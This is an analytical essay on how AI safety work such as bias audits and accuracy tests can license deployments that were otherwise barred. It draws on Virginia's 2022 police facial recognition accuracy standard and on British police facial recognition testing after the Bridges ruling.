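# When Safety Research Legitimizes Deployment That Would Otherwise Be Prohibited

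## What it means for safety work to license a deployment

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from buying or using face recognition software unless a statute expressly authorized it, according to a bill summary from VPAP (2021), a site that tracks Virginia politics. A year later the legislature let them use software that had scored at least 98 percent true positives in federal testing. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes this rule and records that it expired on July 1, 2026. The 2021 ban applied regardless of how well the software worked, while the 2022 law made accuracy the test for which products police could use.

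People who work on AI safety measure how AI systems behave, attack them to find faults, explain their outputs and train them to act as intended. They do this mostly to make the systems less harmful, but their results can also determine whether anyone may use a system. The *licensing effect* of a piece of safety work is its contribution to making a deployment permitted or acceptable, as distinct from making the system safer.

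The same work can make a system safer and license its deployment, and its backers often want it to do both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside auditors with access to AI developers' non-public information, lists better safety and "confident investment and deployment" as separate motives, and notes that they sometimes call for different kinds of audit. The difference matters because wider deployment can increase total harm even when each use becomes safer. Suppose a system wrongs 10 of the 1,000 people in a pilot. Engineers halve the error rate, the agency approves the system, and it goes on to process a million people, wronging 5,000 of them. Whether that is a bad trade depends on what the system does for everyone else, and on how people fared under whatever it replaced.

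Safety work can also license a deployment while adding little safety. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that developers test and repair single components, usually the model, while harm comes from the way components, institutions and people interact. A model can pass every test of its outputs and still cause harm in the office that uses it. The essay compares this approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina. After a levee broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

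### Four barriers

The effect of a technical result depends on what prohibits the deployment. The clearest barrier is a statute, and a result can get past it in two ways. The statute may itself name a test that the system must pass. A lapsed section of the Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, did this for software used by campus police, and also required "minimal performance variations across demographics." Alternatively, the legislature may rewrite a ban because new results seem to answer the objection that got the ban passed.

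Court rulings tend to be narrower. A judge may find that a public body never checked its software for discrimination, or could not explain a decision to the person it affected. Once someone carries out the check or builds a tool to explain such decisions, the reason for the ruling no longer applies, even if the judge never considered whether the body should have such a system at all.

A company's own policy might commit it to holding back a model until certain safeguards exist. Safeguards are measures added around a system to prevent harmful uses or outputs, such as filters or human review. The company writes the rule and usually also judges whether it has met it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this arrangement a structural conflict of interest, and describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

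The last barrier is commercial reluctance rather than a rule. Customers hesitate, procurement officers fear blame, and insurers refuse cover. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harms altogether, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and audits could give them the data to write policies. An audit could also help a buyer show later that it had taken reasonable care. Such an audit makes more people willing to buy the product, even though it may not have changed the product itself.

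A *conditional prohibition* is a ban, pause or refusal that ends once a system passes a stated test or has a stated safeguard. An *unconditional prohibition* is one that no test result or safeguard can lift. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Article 5 rules out certain uses, while other provisions require risk assessment before a product reaches the market. A legislature can still lift an unconditional prohibition, as Virginia's did with its 2021 ban, which no accuracy score could have lifted. Whoever writes a condition into a ban also takes the position that a system which meets the condition is acceptable.

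### Three kinds of technical work

A *bias audit* measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. The auditor picks the groups, runs the system on a sample, and compares, for example, how often it recommends members of each group for a job or how often it is wrong about them. These comparisons can disagree. If 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 25 of 100 in another, a system that makes no errors will select the groups at different rates, so it will pass an audit that compares errors but fail one that compares selection rates. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) observes that the usual conceptions of algorithmic fairness are typically incompatible with one another. An auditor therefore has to choose between them, and the choice can determine whether the system passes.

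In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a system misbehave before others do. The practice comes from penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses into a large one. Red-teaming an AI model produces a list of successful attacks, which the developer can try to block. A short list is hard to interpret, because the system may be robust or the testers may have lacked the skill, time or access to break it. *Frontier AI Auditing* found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. It also credits government testers in Britain and the United States with finding problems that developers fixed before release, which straightforwardly reduces risk.

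An *interpretability tool* is a method for explaining why a model produced an output. One common approach changes the inputs one at a time and reports those that change the model's score the most. Other methods examine the model's internal activity. These tools matter for licensing when a law or a customer requires an explanation. However, a plausible explanation may not match what the model computed, and even an accurate one does not improve a bad decision.

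### Match rates and thresholds

Face recognition software compares two images and produces a similarity score. It reports a match when the score is above the *match threshold*. Two rates measure its accuracy. The *true positive rate* is the share of people who should be matched that the software does match, and the *false positive rate* is the share of people who should not be matched that it matches anyway.

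Take an invented system that scans 100 people who are on a watchlist and 10,000 who are not.

| Match threshold | Watchlisted people matched (of 100) | True positive rate | Other people matched (of 10,000) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 98 | 98% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.70 | 90 | 90% | 10 | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, because pairs of images that score between the two no longer count as matches. At 0.60, the system has a true positive rate of 98 percent, but 100 of its 198 matches are wrong. At 0.70, it misses ten watchlisted people, but only 10 of its 100 matches are wrong. A true positive rate therefore means little without the threshold and the false positive rate.

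### Early statements of the worry

In 2018 the scholars Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called the effort to fix bias in AI a diversion. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* similarly objects that "debiasing" locates the problem in datasets and draws attention away from the social structures around them. If a police force uses a system to watch a neighbourhood, better training data changes whom the system misidentifies, but the police still watch the neighbourhood as they did before.

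The best-known version is *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satirical audit of an invented company that turns elderly people into food. The company's algorithm scans social media and messages for people with few social ties, estimates their age from photographs, and sends drones to collect those who look over 60. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company calls in researchers to make it fair, accountable and transparent, the standard criteria in algorithmic ethics at the time.

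The audit finds that the algorithm selects 44.6 percent of white cisgender men but only 11.2 percent of African-American cisgender women. Engineers respond by adding data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the under-selected groups. The rate for African-American cisgender women then rises to 51.1 percent, while the rate for white cisgender men stays the same. Rates across all groups had ranged from 0.7 to 44.6 percent and now range from 41.2 to 56.9, so the system has become fairer by killing more people. For accountability, each victim gets ten seconds to object, and for transparency, the drone recites the variables behind the decision. Near the end, Keyes and colleagues partly drop the pretense and have imagined critics accuse them of "legitimising their actions with the stamp of scientific approval".

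Two of the three returned to the theme seven years later in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026). It satirizes pluralistic alignment, which trains language models to reflect the differing values of many communities. The paper's fictional company scores its model by the gap between the rate at which it mulches each group and the rate the community prefers, so an error of 0.00 for dissidents means that it mulches them at exactly the preferred rate. A model that passes the company's own evaluation earns a badge reading "ALIGNED". The paper states in a footnote that it does not condemn all alignment work.

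The two satires show that a system could in principle meet every technical standard of fairness, accountability or alignment and still be something nobody should build. They are not evidence of how often real safety work has helped to get such a system deployed.

*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023), an essay for Tech Policy Press, draws a warning about AI from *The First Civil Right*, political scientist Naomi Murakawa's book on American prisons. In Murakawa's account, the Truman administration set out to protect Black Americans from white mobs and framed the goal as freedom from "lawless violence", which lent legitimacy to violence that followed the rules. Reformers who might have challenged state violence as such worked on procedure instead, and the aim drifted from ending violence to modernizing the police. Chen feared that "safe AI" would likewise leave activists with only audits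 and risk assessments to fight data extraction and the decline of workers' power. Chen agreed that AI should be safe. The essay, published two weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI, argues by analogy and does not name an AI system that was allowed to be deployed because of a safety exercise.

### Permission by test in aviation and medicine

Airline passengers rely on a licensing effect. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, fatal accidents were routine in the early years of commercial flight, and industry leaders asked for federal safety standards because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots. The industry then grew as its leaders had hoped, and few people call the result a failure.

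Medicine also adopted stricter rules after disasters. The United States made approval before sale mandatory after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Since 1962, makers of new drugs have also had to show substantial evidence that the drug works, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. The victims of thalidomide prompted that change. By 1961 doctors had linked the drug to about 10,000 serious birth defects. Thalidomide later became a good argument for conditional permission, because an unconditional ban would have kept it from leprosy patients it could help. *FDA Approves the New Thalidomide* (DePalma, 1998) reported that the agency cleared it in July 1998 for one serious complication of leprosy, with unprecedented limits on distribution. In controlled trials, at least 70 to 80 percent of patients had responded, against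 about 25 percent on placebo (FDA, 1998).

AI products already go through this system. The FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which urges governments to consider approval rules for the most capable AI models.

Incentives also provide a strong argument for letting safety work license deployment. Where buyers cannot check safety claims, a careful developer bears higher costs than a careless one that makes the same claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that credible audits let buyers reward the careful developer. On this view, few companies would fund safety tests if passing them never opened a market.

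How far the analogy with aircraft and drug approval applies to an AI system depends first on what people object to. Early aircraft crashed, and certification addressed that problem. But if someone objects to police identifying faces in a crowd, a more accurate system doesn't resolve the objection, because it makes the police better at identifying people. The analogy also depends on the tester's power and independence. A drug regulator can refuse approval, and the company has to prove that its drug is beneficial as well as safe. Aviation made certification less independent, and excessive self-certification was behind the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. At the end of 2025, outside assessment of AI was voluntary and mostly one-off, and assessors depended on the goodwill of the companies they assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats these weaknesses as reasons to build better audits, which seems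 right for systems whose only fault is that they might malfunction.

### Four questions for any case

Safety work often precedes a deployment without having licensed it. Four questions help to tell the difference.

Safety work can license a deployment only if a law, ruling, policy or reluctant customer was blocking it. Otherwise, the work can only have affected how safe the system was.

Technical work answers the original objection only if it measured or fixed what the objection was about. A good result on error rates, for example, does not address a complaint about surveillance. Work on a problem that decision-makers could see may also leave hidden problems in place.

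A statute that names a benchmark, or a release announcement that relies on test results, is fair evidence that safety work influenced the decision. It is not proof, because officials and executives sometimes cite a test to defend a choice they have already made. It is harder to establish the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the safety work. The deployment might have been delayed longer, refused permanently, or launched anyway with less testing.

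After deployment, use may have spread well beyond the setting the testers examined, or the safeguards may have lapsed. Errors may have fallen as promised. Sometimes the results were bad enough that the people in charge abandoned the system.

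## Virginia: an accuracy standard replaces a ban on police facial recognition

### How error rates became the main objection

By the time Virginia's legislature took up police facial recognition, the best-known criticism of the technology was that it was less accurate for some groups than for others. Much of that criticism goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified people's gender from photographs. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone. The products misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 20.8 to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

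*Gender Shades* measured how well software guesses a person's gender, not how well it identifies them, which is what police would use it for. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests algorithms submitted by their developers, did measure identification. In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published the agency's report on demographic differences. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

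The rate of false positives, or wrongful matches, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Algorithms developed in the United States tended to produce more false positives for Asian, African American and Native American faces than for white ones when comparing one photograph with another. Rates of missed matches varied much less, often by a factor below three. Not every algorithm showed these gaps. Virginia later set its numerical standard for missed matches, where large gaps were usually not found.

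Three large companies restricted or withdrew their face recognition products in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it had stopped offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year, and later extended the suspension. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. This was a conditional prohibition, but a lower error rate would not have met the condition.

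Accuracy gaps between vendors in NIST's tests have since narrowed, and companies are competing on scalability, profile views and real-world performance, according to *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026). The gaps between vendors could narrow without any one product treating demographic groups more equally.

### The vote to lift the ban

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies, etc* (2021) banned local and campus police from using facial recognition from July 1 of that year, even if they already had the software. It required any later act authorizing the technology to give the police agency exclusive control of the software and to allow access to the data only with a warrant. It did not require such an act to set an accuracy standard. The ban did not cover the State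 Police.

Insurance Journal reported in March 2022 that several lawmakers had later described the ban as a temporary measure that gave them time to evaluate the technology. By then, eight months after the ban took effect, both chambers had approved SB 741, a bill to replace it.

The bill nearly failed. The roll calls in LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022) show that the House of Delegates defeated it 46 to 53 on March 3, agreed the same day to reconsider it, and passed an amended version 54 to 42 on March 9. The Senate accepted that version 27 to 13. Governor Glenn Youngkin then proposed further amendments. The House tied 49 to 49 on these before approving them 50 to 46.

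Both parties split on the bill. According to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats voted for it in the House. In the Senate, 16 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted for it, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. The association represents security companies and favored the bill. Other businesses also pressed for it. Clearview AI, which built its face database largely from social media photographs, hired six lobbyists, according to a Virginia Mercury report cited in Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the governor to sign the bill in its *SB 741 Support Letter* (2022).

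Scott Surovell, the Democrat who sponsored the bill in the Senate, argued that it would help police solve and prosecute crimes more efficiently, and that it would add restrictions and accountability to the State Police's use of facial recognition, which had almost none. Delegate Jay Leftwich, a Republican, likewise told the House that the State Police were already using the technology, so the choice was whether they did so with guardrails. Glenn Davis, another Republican delegate, compared the technology to an officer looking through hundreds of photographs by hand. Supporters also cited recent murders in Northern Virginia in which they thought a search might have produced a lead.

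Some of them did address accuracy. Christian Quinn, a retired police major who had led an analysis unit in Northern Virginia, told a committee that police had used the technology in thousands of cases with no misidentifications. This is one former official's account, and a unit that passes leads to detectives may not hear about every mistake. Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat, cited 25 years of professional experience and said that as a Black man who had been profiled, he did not take the matter lightly.

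Opponents objected both to the software's errors and to how police could use it. Delegate Marcia Price, a Democrat, told the House about Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly linked his driver's license photo to a theft from a watch store. Senator Ryan McDougle, a Republican, conceded that the technology could help investigators but thought it dangerous and the bill too loose. The ACLU of Virginia called the software unreliable on Black and Brown faces. It also objected that police could, without a warrant and with little oversight, search millions of images of people who had simply posted photos of themselves online.

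An accuracy standard addresses the Williams case and the ACLU's complaint about unreliable software. It does not address warrants, and lawmakers dropped the warrant requirement that the 2021 act had set for any future authorization.

### What the 98 percent clause required

The enacted text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), required every algorithm to have reached a true positive rate of at least 98 percent in NIST testing on "one or more datasets relevant to the application". A separate clause required "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

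Several summaries describe a stricter standard than the one enacted. The bill summary on LegiScan gives the standard as 98 percent true positives across all demographic groups. Insurance Journal described it in much the same way, as did the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council in its 2026 update, which trains police and prosecutors. Biometric Update reported it as a maximum error rate of 2 percent regardless of group. Under the enacted wording, one good score on one relevant dataset was enough to meet the 98 percent requirement, and the score could be an average over everyone in that dataset.

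Suppose a product finds the right person 99 percent of the time in sharp mugshots and 85 percent of the time in stills from shop cameras. It would meet the numerical standard if officials accepted the mugshots as relevant, even if police mostly searched with camera stills. The Division of Purchases and Supply, the state's purchasing office, was responsible for deciding whether they were relevant. NIST could not make that decision because its program was not set up to certify products against an accuracy standard, as the Security Industry Association acknowledged.

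The clause on demographic variation gave no number for "minimal" and did not specify which kind of error counted as performance. The 2019 NIST report found the widest demographic gaps in false positive rates. Even if the purchasing office had compared those rates, a product that wrongly matched members of every group equally often would have satisfied the clause.

The 98 percent clause set no limit on false positives, and their number grows with the size of the database. Two hypothetical products could both have a true positive rate of 98 percent, while Product A matches 1 in 10,000 of the people it should not match and Product B matches 1 in 1,000,000. If police search for a suspect who is not in the database, every match is an innocent person, and the expected number of wrongful matches is the size of the database multiplied by the false positive rate.

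| People in the database | Innocent people matched by Product A | Innocent people matched by Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

In a database of a million people, Product A returns about 100 innocent people per search and Product B returns about one. If the errors are independent, even Product B returns at least one innocent person in about 63 percent of searches. Both products meet the 98 percent standard. Their false positive rates differ by a factor of 100, which is within the range NIST found between demographic groups, so the two columns could also describe one product's results for two groups.

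The last row has some basis in news coverage of the bill. The Burke Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto* reported that the bill might let police search billions of images scraped from social media.

Investigators often set no match threshold and have the software return a fixed number of the most similar faces. A list of 50 different people contains at least 49 who are not the suspect, however accurate the software is. The officers who read the list determine what happens to those 49.

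### The law's other limits

SB 741 allowed police to run facial recognition searches for 14 purposes, including identifying a crime suspect on reasonable suspicion, a missing person, a trafficking victim or a dead body. Police could not cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant, though a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. The law also required the State Police to write a model policy with procedures for a second examiner to confirm initial findings. Local departments had to adopt that policy or write their own that was at least as strict.

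The new law prohibited police from tracking an identified person through public spaces in real time and from building a face database from live video. Departments had to notify their local government 30 days before buying a system, keep a record of every search, and publish yearly figures. An operator who ran an unauthorized search committed a misdemeanor, and a second violation meant dismissal. The same restrictions on use applied to the State Police, which the 2021 ban had not covered.

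These rules addressed more of the opponents' case than the accuracy standard did. The rule on affidavits would probably have helped someone in Williams's position, but it excluded only the match itself, not evidence that the match led to. An officer could put the matched person's photograph in a lineup and, if a witness picked it out, cite that identification in an affidavit. Because the software selects people who resemble the suspect, a witness is unusually likely to mistake an innocent person it returns for the suspect.

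### Permission without much use

The legislature asked for a review of how police used their new powers, including how accurate identification was across demographic groups. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services published the review, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies*, in November 2025. No police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024, so there was no data to analyze, and the review made no recommendations.

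The State Police had not reported any use of facial recognition in 2022, 2023 or 2024 either, which seems inconsistent with Leftwich's remark in March 2022 that they were using it. They did have a system, supplied by DataWorks Plus with algorithms from Rank One Computing, and gave it up in March 2024.

The department was puzzled by the lack of reports, so it surveyed 199 local and campus police departments in May and June 2025 and got 154 usable responses. Of these, 151 said they had not used face recognition in 2023 or 2024, including through another agency or a commercial vendor. Of the three that said they had, two had withheld their figures to protect ongoing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third had not known it was supposed to report. Official reports therefore missed at least some use, and 35 departments did not answer the survey, but the responses make widespread use unlikely.

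Of the 151 departments that had not used the technology, 132 had never considered it. They could give several reasons.

| Reason for not considering face recognition | Departments (of 132) |
|---|---|
| Lack of money | 67 |
| Had simply never thought of it | 57 |
| Lack of staff | 37 |
| Not useful for their investigations | 22 |
| Difficulty complying with the model policy or reporting rules | 8 |

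Another 11 gave other reasons, including residents' concerns and public suspicion of surveillance technology. The remaining 19 departments had considered face recognition and decided against it, 13 of them for lack of money. One department did blame the legislature, and would not spend tax money while the rules were "a moving target". Of the 132 departments, 106 said they would not look into the technology in the next two years, and 26 said they would.

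These results weaken the claim that the accuracy standard licensed deployment, but they don't refute it. SB 741 legalized police use of facial recognition that had been illegal, on the condition that the software pass a NIST test. But a lack of money or interest, rather than the ban, had stopped most departments, and no test result could change that. British police, by contrast, expanded their use of face recognition while testing for bias continued.

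The survey results are harder to explain for departments that had relied on the technology before 2021. If Quinn's figure of thousands of cases is right, some agencies in Northern Virginia had used it heavily, and the ban must have hindered their work to some extent. The results do not identify individual departments, so it is unclear whether those agencies were among the three that used it again, did not respond to the survey, or had lost interest.

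The legislature would probably have lifted the ban even without an accuracy standard. Supporters talked mostly about unsolved crimes and the rules for officers, and the legislature's amendments included the ban on real-time tracking and the extension to the State Police. Elsewhere, lawmakers loosened bans without any such standard. Vermont, for example, banned police use in 2020 and the next year exempted software for analyzing evidence in child sexual exploitation cases, according to the Security Industry Association. The standard may have reassured some hesitant Virginia legislators, and a few would have been enough in a House that split 50 to 46, but the roll calls don't show whether it did.

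The permission expired on July 1, 2026, a date set in the act, regardless of how any product had performed. The Code of Virginia again contains the 2021 ban for local and campus police. For the State Police, the code's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* listed no replacement for the expiring section. The State Police were never under the 2021 ban, so neither the accuracy standard nor the prohibition on real-time tracking now appears to apply to them.

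## Britain: bias testing and the spread of police facial recognition

Britain never had a statute that banned police facial recognition, as Virginia did, or one written to permit it. Police forces started using the technology under general policing and data protection law, and a court ruling later became an obstacle. In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. South Wales Police tried it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019.

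Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street and once at a defense industry exhibition. He took the police to court with the support of the campaign group Liberty, and lost in 2019. On appeal he won on three of his five grounds, according to the Court of Appeal's official summary of the ruling, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges)* (2020).

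### What the Court of Appeal objected to

The court held that South Wales Police gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to set up the cameras. The judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (Judiciary of England and Wales), quotes a police document that let officers add "other persons where intelligence is required", which in effect covered anyone who interested the police. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had used the cameras at all sorts of events, which did not limit where it could use them. Clear published policies could fix both faults, and the judges did not require an act of Parliament.

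Bridges also won his challenge to the force's data protection assessment, which must identify the risks to people whose data an organization handles. South Wales Police had assumed in it that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. The excessive discretion meant that they did, so the assessment missed the resulting risks. A force that fixed its policies could rewrite its assessment to match.

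His other successful ground concerned bias. Under the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that South Wales Police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased. He did not allege that it was, and the court saw no clear evidence of bias. NEC, the Japanese company that developed the software, would not disclose details of its training data because it considered them commercially sensitive. The court found this understandable but held that the force still had to satisfy itself about bias, directly or through independent checks.

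The force offered figures from a constable, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false. He found that 98.5 percent of the false alerts involved white people and saw no sign of bias. But the system deleted the data of everyone it did not match, as a privacy safeguard, so nobody knew what share of the passers-by were white. White people got more than their share of false alerts if that figure was 90 percent, but if it was 99.5 percent, everyone else got about three times their share.

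A laboratory test could answer the objection about bias, but not the ones about discretion and data protection. The test did not need to produce a good result, because the judges described the equality duty as one of process, not outcome. Once a public body has rigorously considered how a policy affects different groups, it decides for itself how much weight to give what it has learned. Other parts of the Equality Act prohibit discrimination itself, but Bridges had not sued under them.

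Bridges lost on proportionality, the ground closest to an objection to live facial recognition itself. The court thought the potential benefits were great and the intrusion on him was minor. It added that a negligible intrusion does not become more serious because many other people experience it too. The ruling therefore prohibited police from scanning crowds only until they tightened their policies and checked their software.

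### The 2023 laboratory test

The Metropolitan Police in London (the Met) and South Wales Police asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test the NEC software they both used. The Home Office, the interior ministry, paid for the work. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the design and results.

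In July and August 2022, the laboratory sent 405 volunteers through the crowds at four police deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and some were police cadets. The volunteers made about 4,000 passes. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when. An estimated 132,000 members of the public passed the cameras on the same days.

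The testers later replayed the video through the software. They put the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist to measure the true positive rate. To measure the false positive rate, they left those photographs out and used about 178,000 police custody photographs of other people, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. This watchlist was about 20 times the size of any the police had used. Mansfield wanted it that large because one of realistic size would have produced too few errors to compare.

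| Match threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 22 of the 111 Black volunteers at least once, compared with 3 of the 170 white ones. At 0.60, the default setting, Mansfield also ran the software with slightly looser rules for detecting faces. The true positive rate rose to 89 percent, and the software wrongly matched seven people, four of them Asian and three Black. The police and their critics later argued about these results. Mansfield estimated that, with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, the software would raise a false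 alert for one passer-by in 6,000.

Mansfield concluded that the system was "equitable" at 0.60 and above. One of the study's criteria was that any difference between groups should not be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large at least 5 percent of the time. This criterion is easier to meet in a small study, because chance produces bigger differences in small samples. The software recognized Black women on 83 percent of their passes and everyone else on 90 percent. Chance would produce a gap that large 5.1 percent of the time, so the gap did not count against the system.

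Police leaders welcomed the study. Jeremy Vaughan, the chief constable of South Wales, said it confirmed that his force's use of the technology did not discriminate by gender, age or race, and gave him confidence that the force was meeting its equality obligations. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, called it the first independent scientific evidence police had on demographic differences. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reported both comments. The summary on a police website, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), made the narrower claim that the differences were not significant at some settings. Mansfield told a parliamentary committee much the same, adding that the system showed bias against Black people at low thresholds but that police probably did not use those, according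 to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

The cameras were already back in London, so the study did not cause their return. Computer Weekly reported that the Met scanned 144,366 faces in six deployments between February and July 2022 and made eight arrests. The council of Newham, a London borough, had voted unanimously that police should not use the technology there until safeguards against discrimination were in place, but the Met and the Home Office had indicated that they would not stop. The study gave the police the evidence they had lacked in the Bridges case and made continued use easier to defend in court and in public.

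The Minderoo Centre at Cambridge University also welcomed the tests, saying that they answered calls for independent scrutiny, though it wanted further work on fairness and accountability. Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, said that the results confirmed significant race and sex biases, even if police could use settings to mitigate them. She argued that forces with a record of institutional racism should not have the technology at all.

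### What seven errors can show, and what none can

Pete Fussey, a sociologist who had reviewed the Met's early trials, objected in 2025 that the force was claiming more than the study had found. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes him as saying that the study's conclusions rested on "just seven false matches" from a system that had analyzed millions of faces.

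Fussey was right that seven errors can reveal only a large bias. Black volunteers made 29 percent of the passes, so if the software treated everyone alike, about two of the seven people it wrongly matched would be Black. At least five would have to be Black for the excess to be significant on a simple test. If the software were twice as likely to make a false match for a Black person as for anyone else, the expected number would rise only to about three, and a study with seven errors would find a significant difference about 15 percent of the time.

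Even the seven errors hint at bias. None of the people was white, though white volunteers made 45 percent of the passes. If error rates were equal, the probability of this would be 0.55 to the power of seven, or about 1.5 percent. Mansfield reports that the imbalance at 0.60 was not significant, but does not give the probability behind that judgment. This evidence calls for caution, because one can always find something odd in seven events after the fact, and the chance that one ethnic group or another would be missing was about 22 percent. But NIST's 2019 tests in the United States give reason to expect an excess of false matches among Asian and Black people, and the same pattern appears more strongly at 0.58 and 0.56.

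Fussey also said that the study had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the threshold the Met was using by then, but this was wrong. Mansfield tested that threshold and found no false matches. That is better for the police than seven, but still compatible with some errors. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out how many. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A test of *n* tries with no errors therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*.

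With 4,000 passes, the limit is 0.075 percent, or about one in 1,300. False matches become rarer as the watchlist shrinks, so with 10,000 photographs instead of 178,000, the limit is about one in 24,000. On the busiest day of the study, when about 38,000 people walked past, that would have meant an average of at most one or two false alerts. The limit is looser for any one group because each group made fewer passes. Black volunteers made about 1,160, so their limit with the smaller watchlist is about one in 6,900.

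The absence of errors is even less informative about the gap between groups. Suppose that, with a watchlist of 10,000, the software gives a false alert for one in 20,000 Black passers-by and one in 200,000 white passers-by, a tenfold difference. A study of this size would still have about a 30 percent chance of recording no errors in either group.

These calculations make the study's evidence look stronger than it is, because its passes were not independent. The same 405 people walked past about ten times each, and some faces are much more likely than others to be falsely matched. At 0.62, one Black woman accounted for both errors. If people rather than passes are counted, the result at 0.64 is based on 111 Black volunteers, so up to 2.7 percent of Black people could have faces that the software would wrongly match to someone on the large watchlist.

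The police have far more data from their own deployments. The Met said that only one in more than 33,000 "potential matches" in 2024 had proved wrong. But such figures have the same gap as Constable Edgell's, because the software still deletes the faces it does not match. The police can count false alerts by ethnicity, but they cannot count how many people of each ethnicity walked past.

### A higher threshold, for one month

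British police also use face recognition after a crime. They submit a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop camera, and a separate national system compares it with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. NPL's 2023 study included searches like this with NEC's software, which ranked the right person first every time. However, the pictures were clear and only a day or two old, and the result counted only searches for people in the database. Bias is more likely to appear when the person is not in the database and the software returns somebody else.

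Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* uses documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to reconstruct what happened when testers found such a bias. There had been earlier signs of it in 2022, when the Home Office tested a new version of the database's algorithm and found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one but produced more false positives for women than for men.

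In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a further NPL review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month.

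The Home Office made the bias public more than a year later, in December 2025. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that, at one setting, the false positive rate was 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had not known about the bias either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

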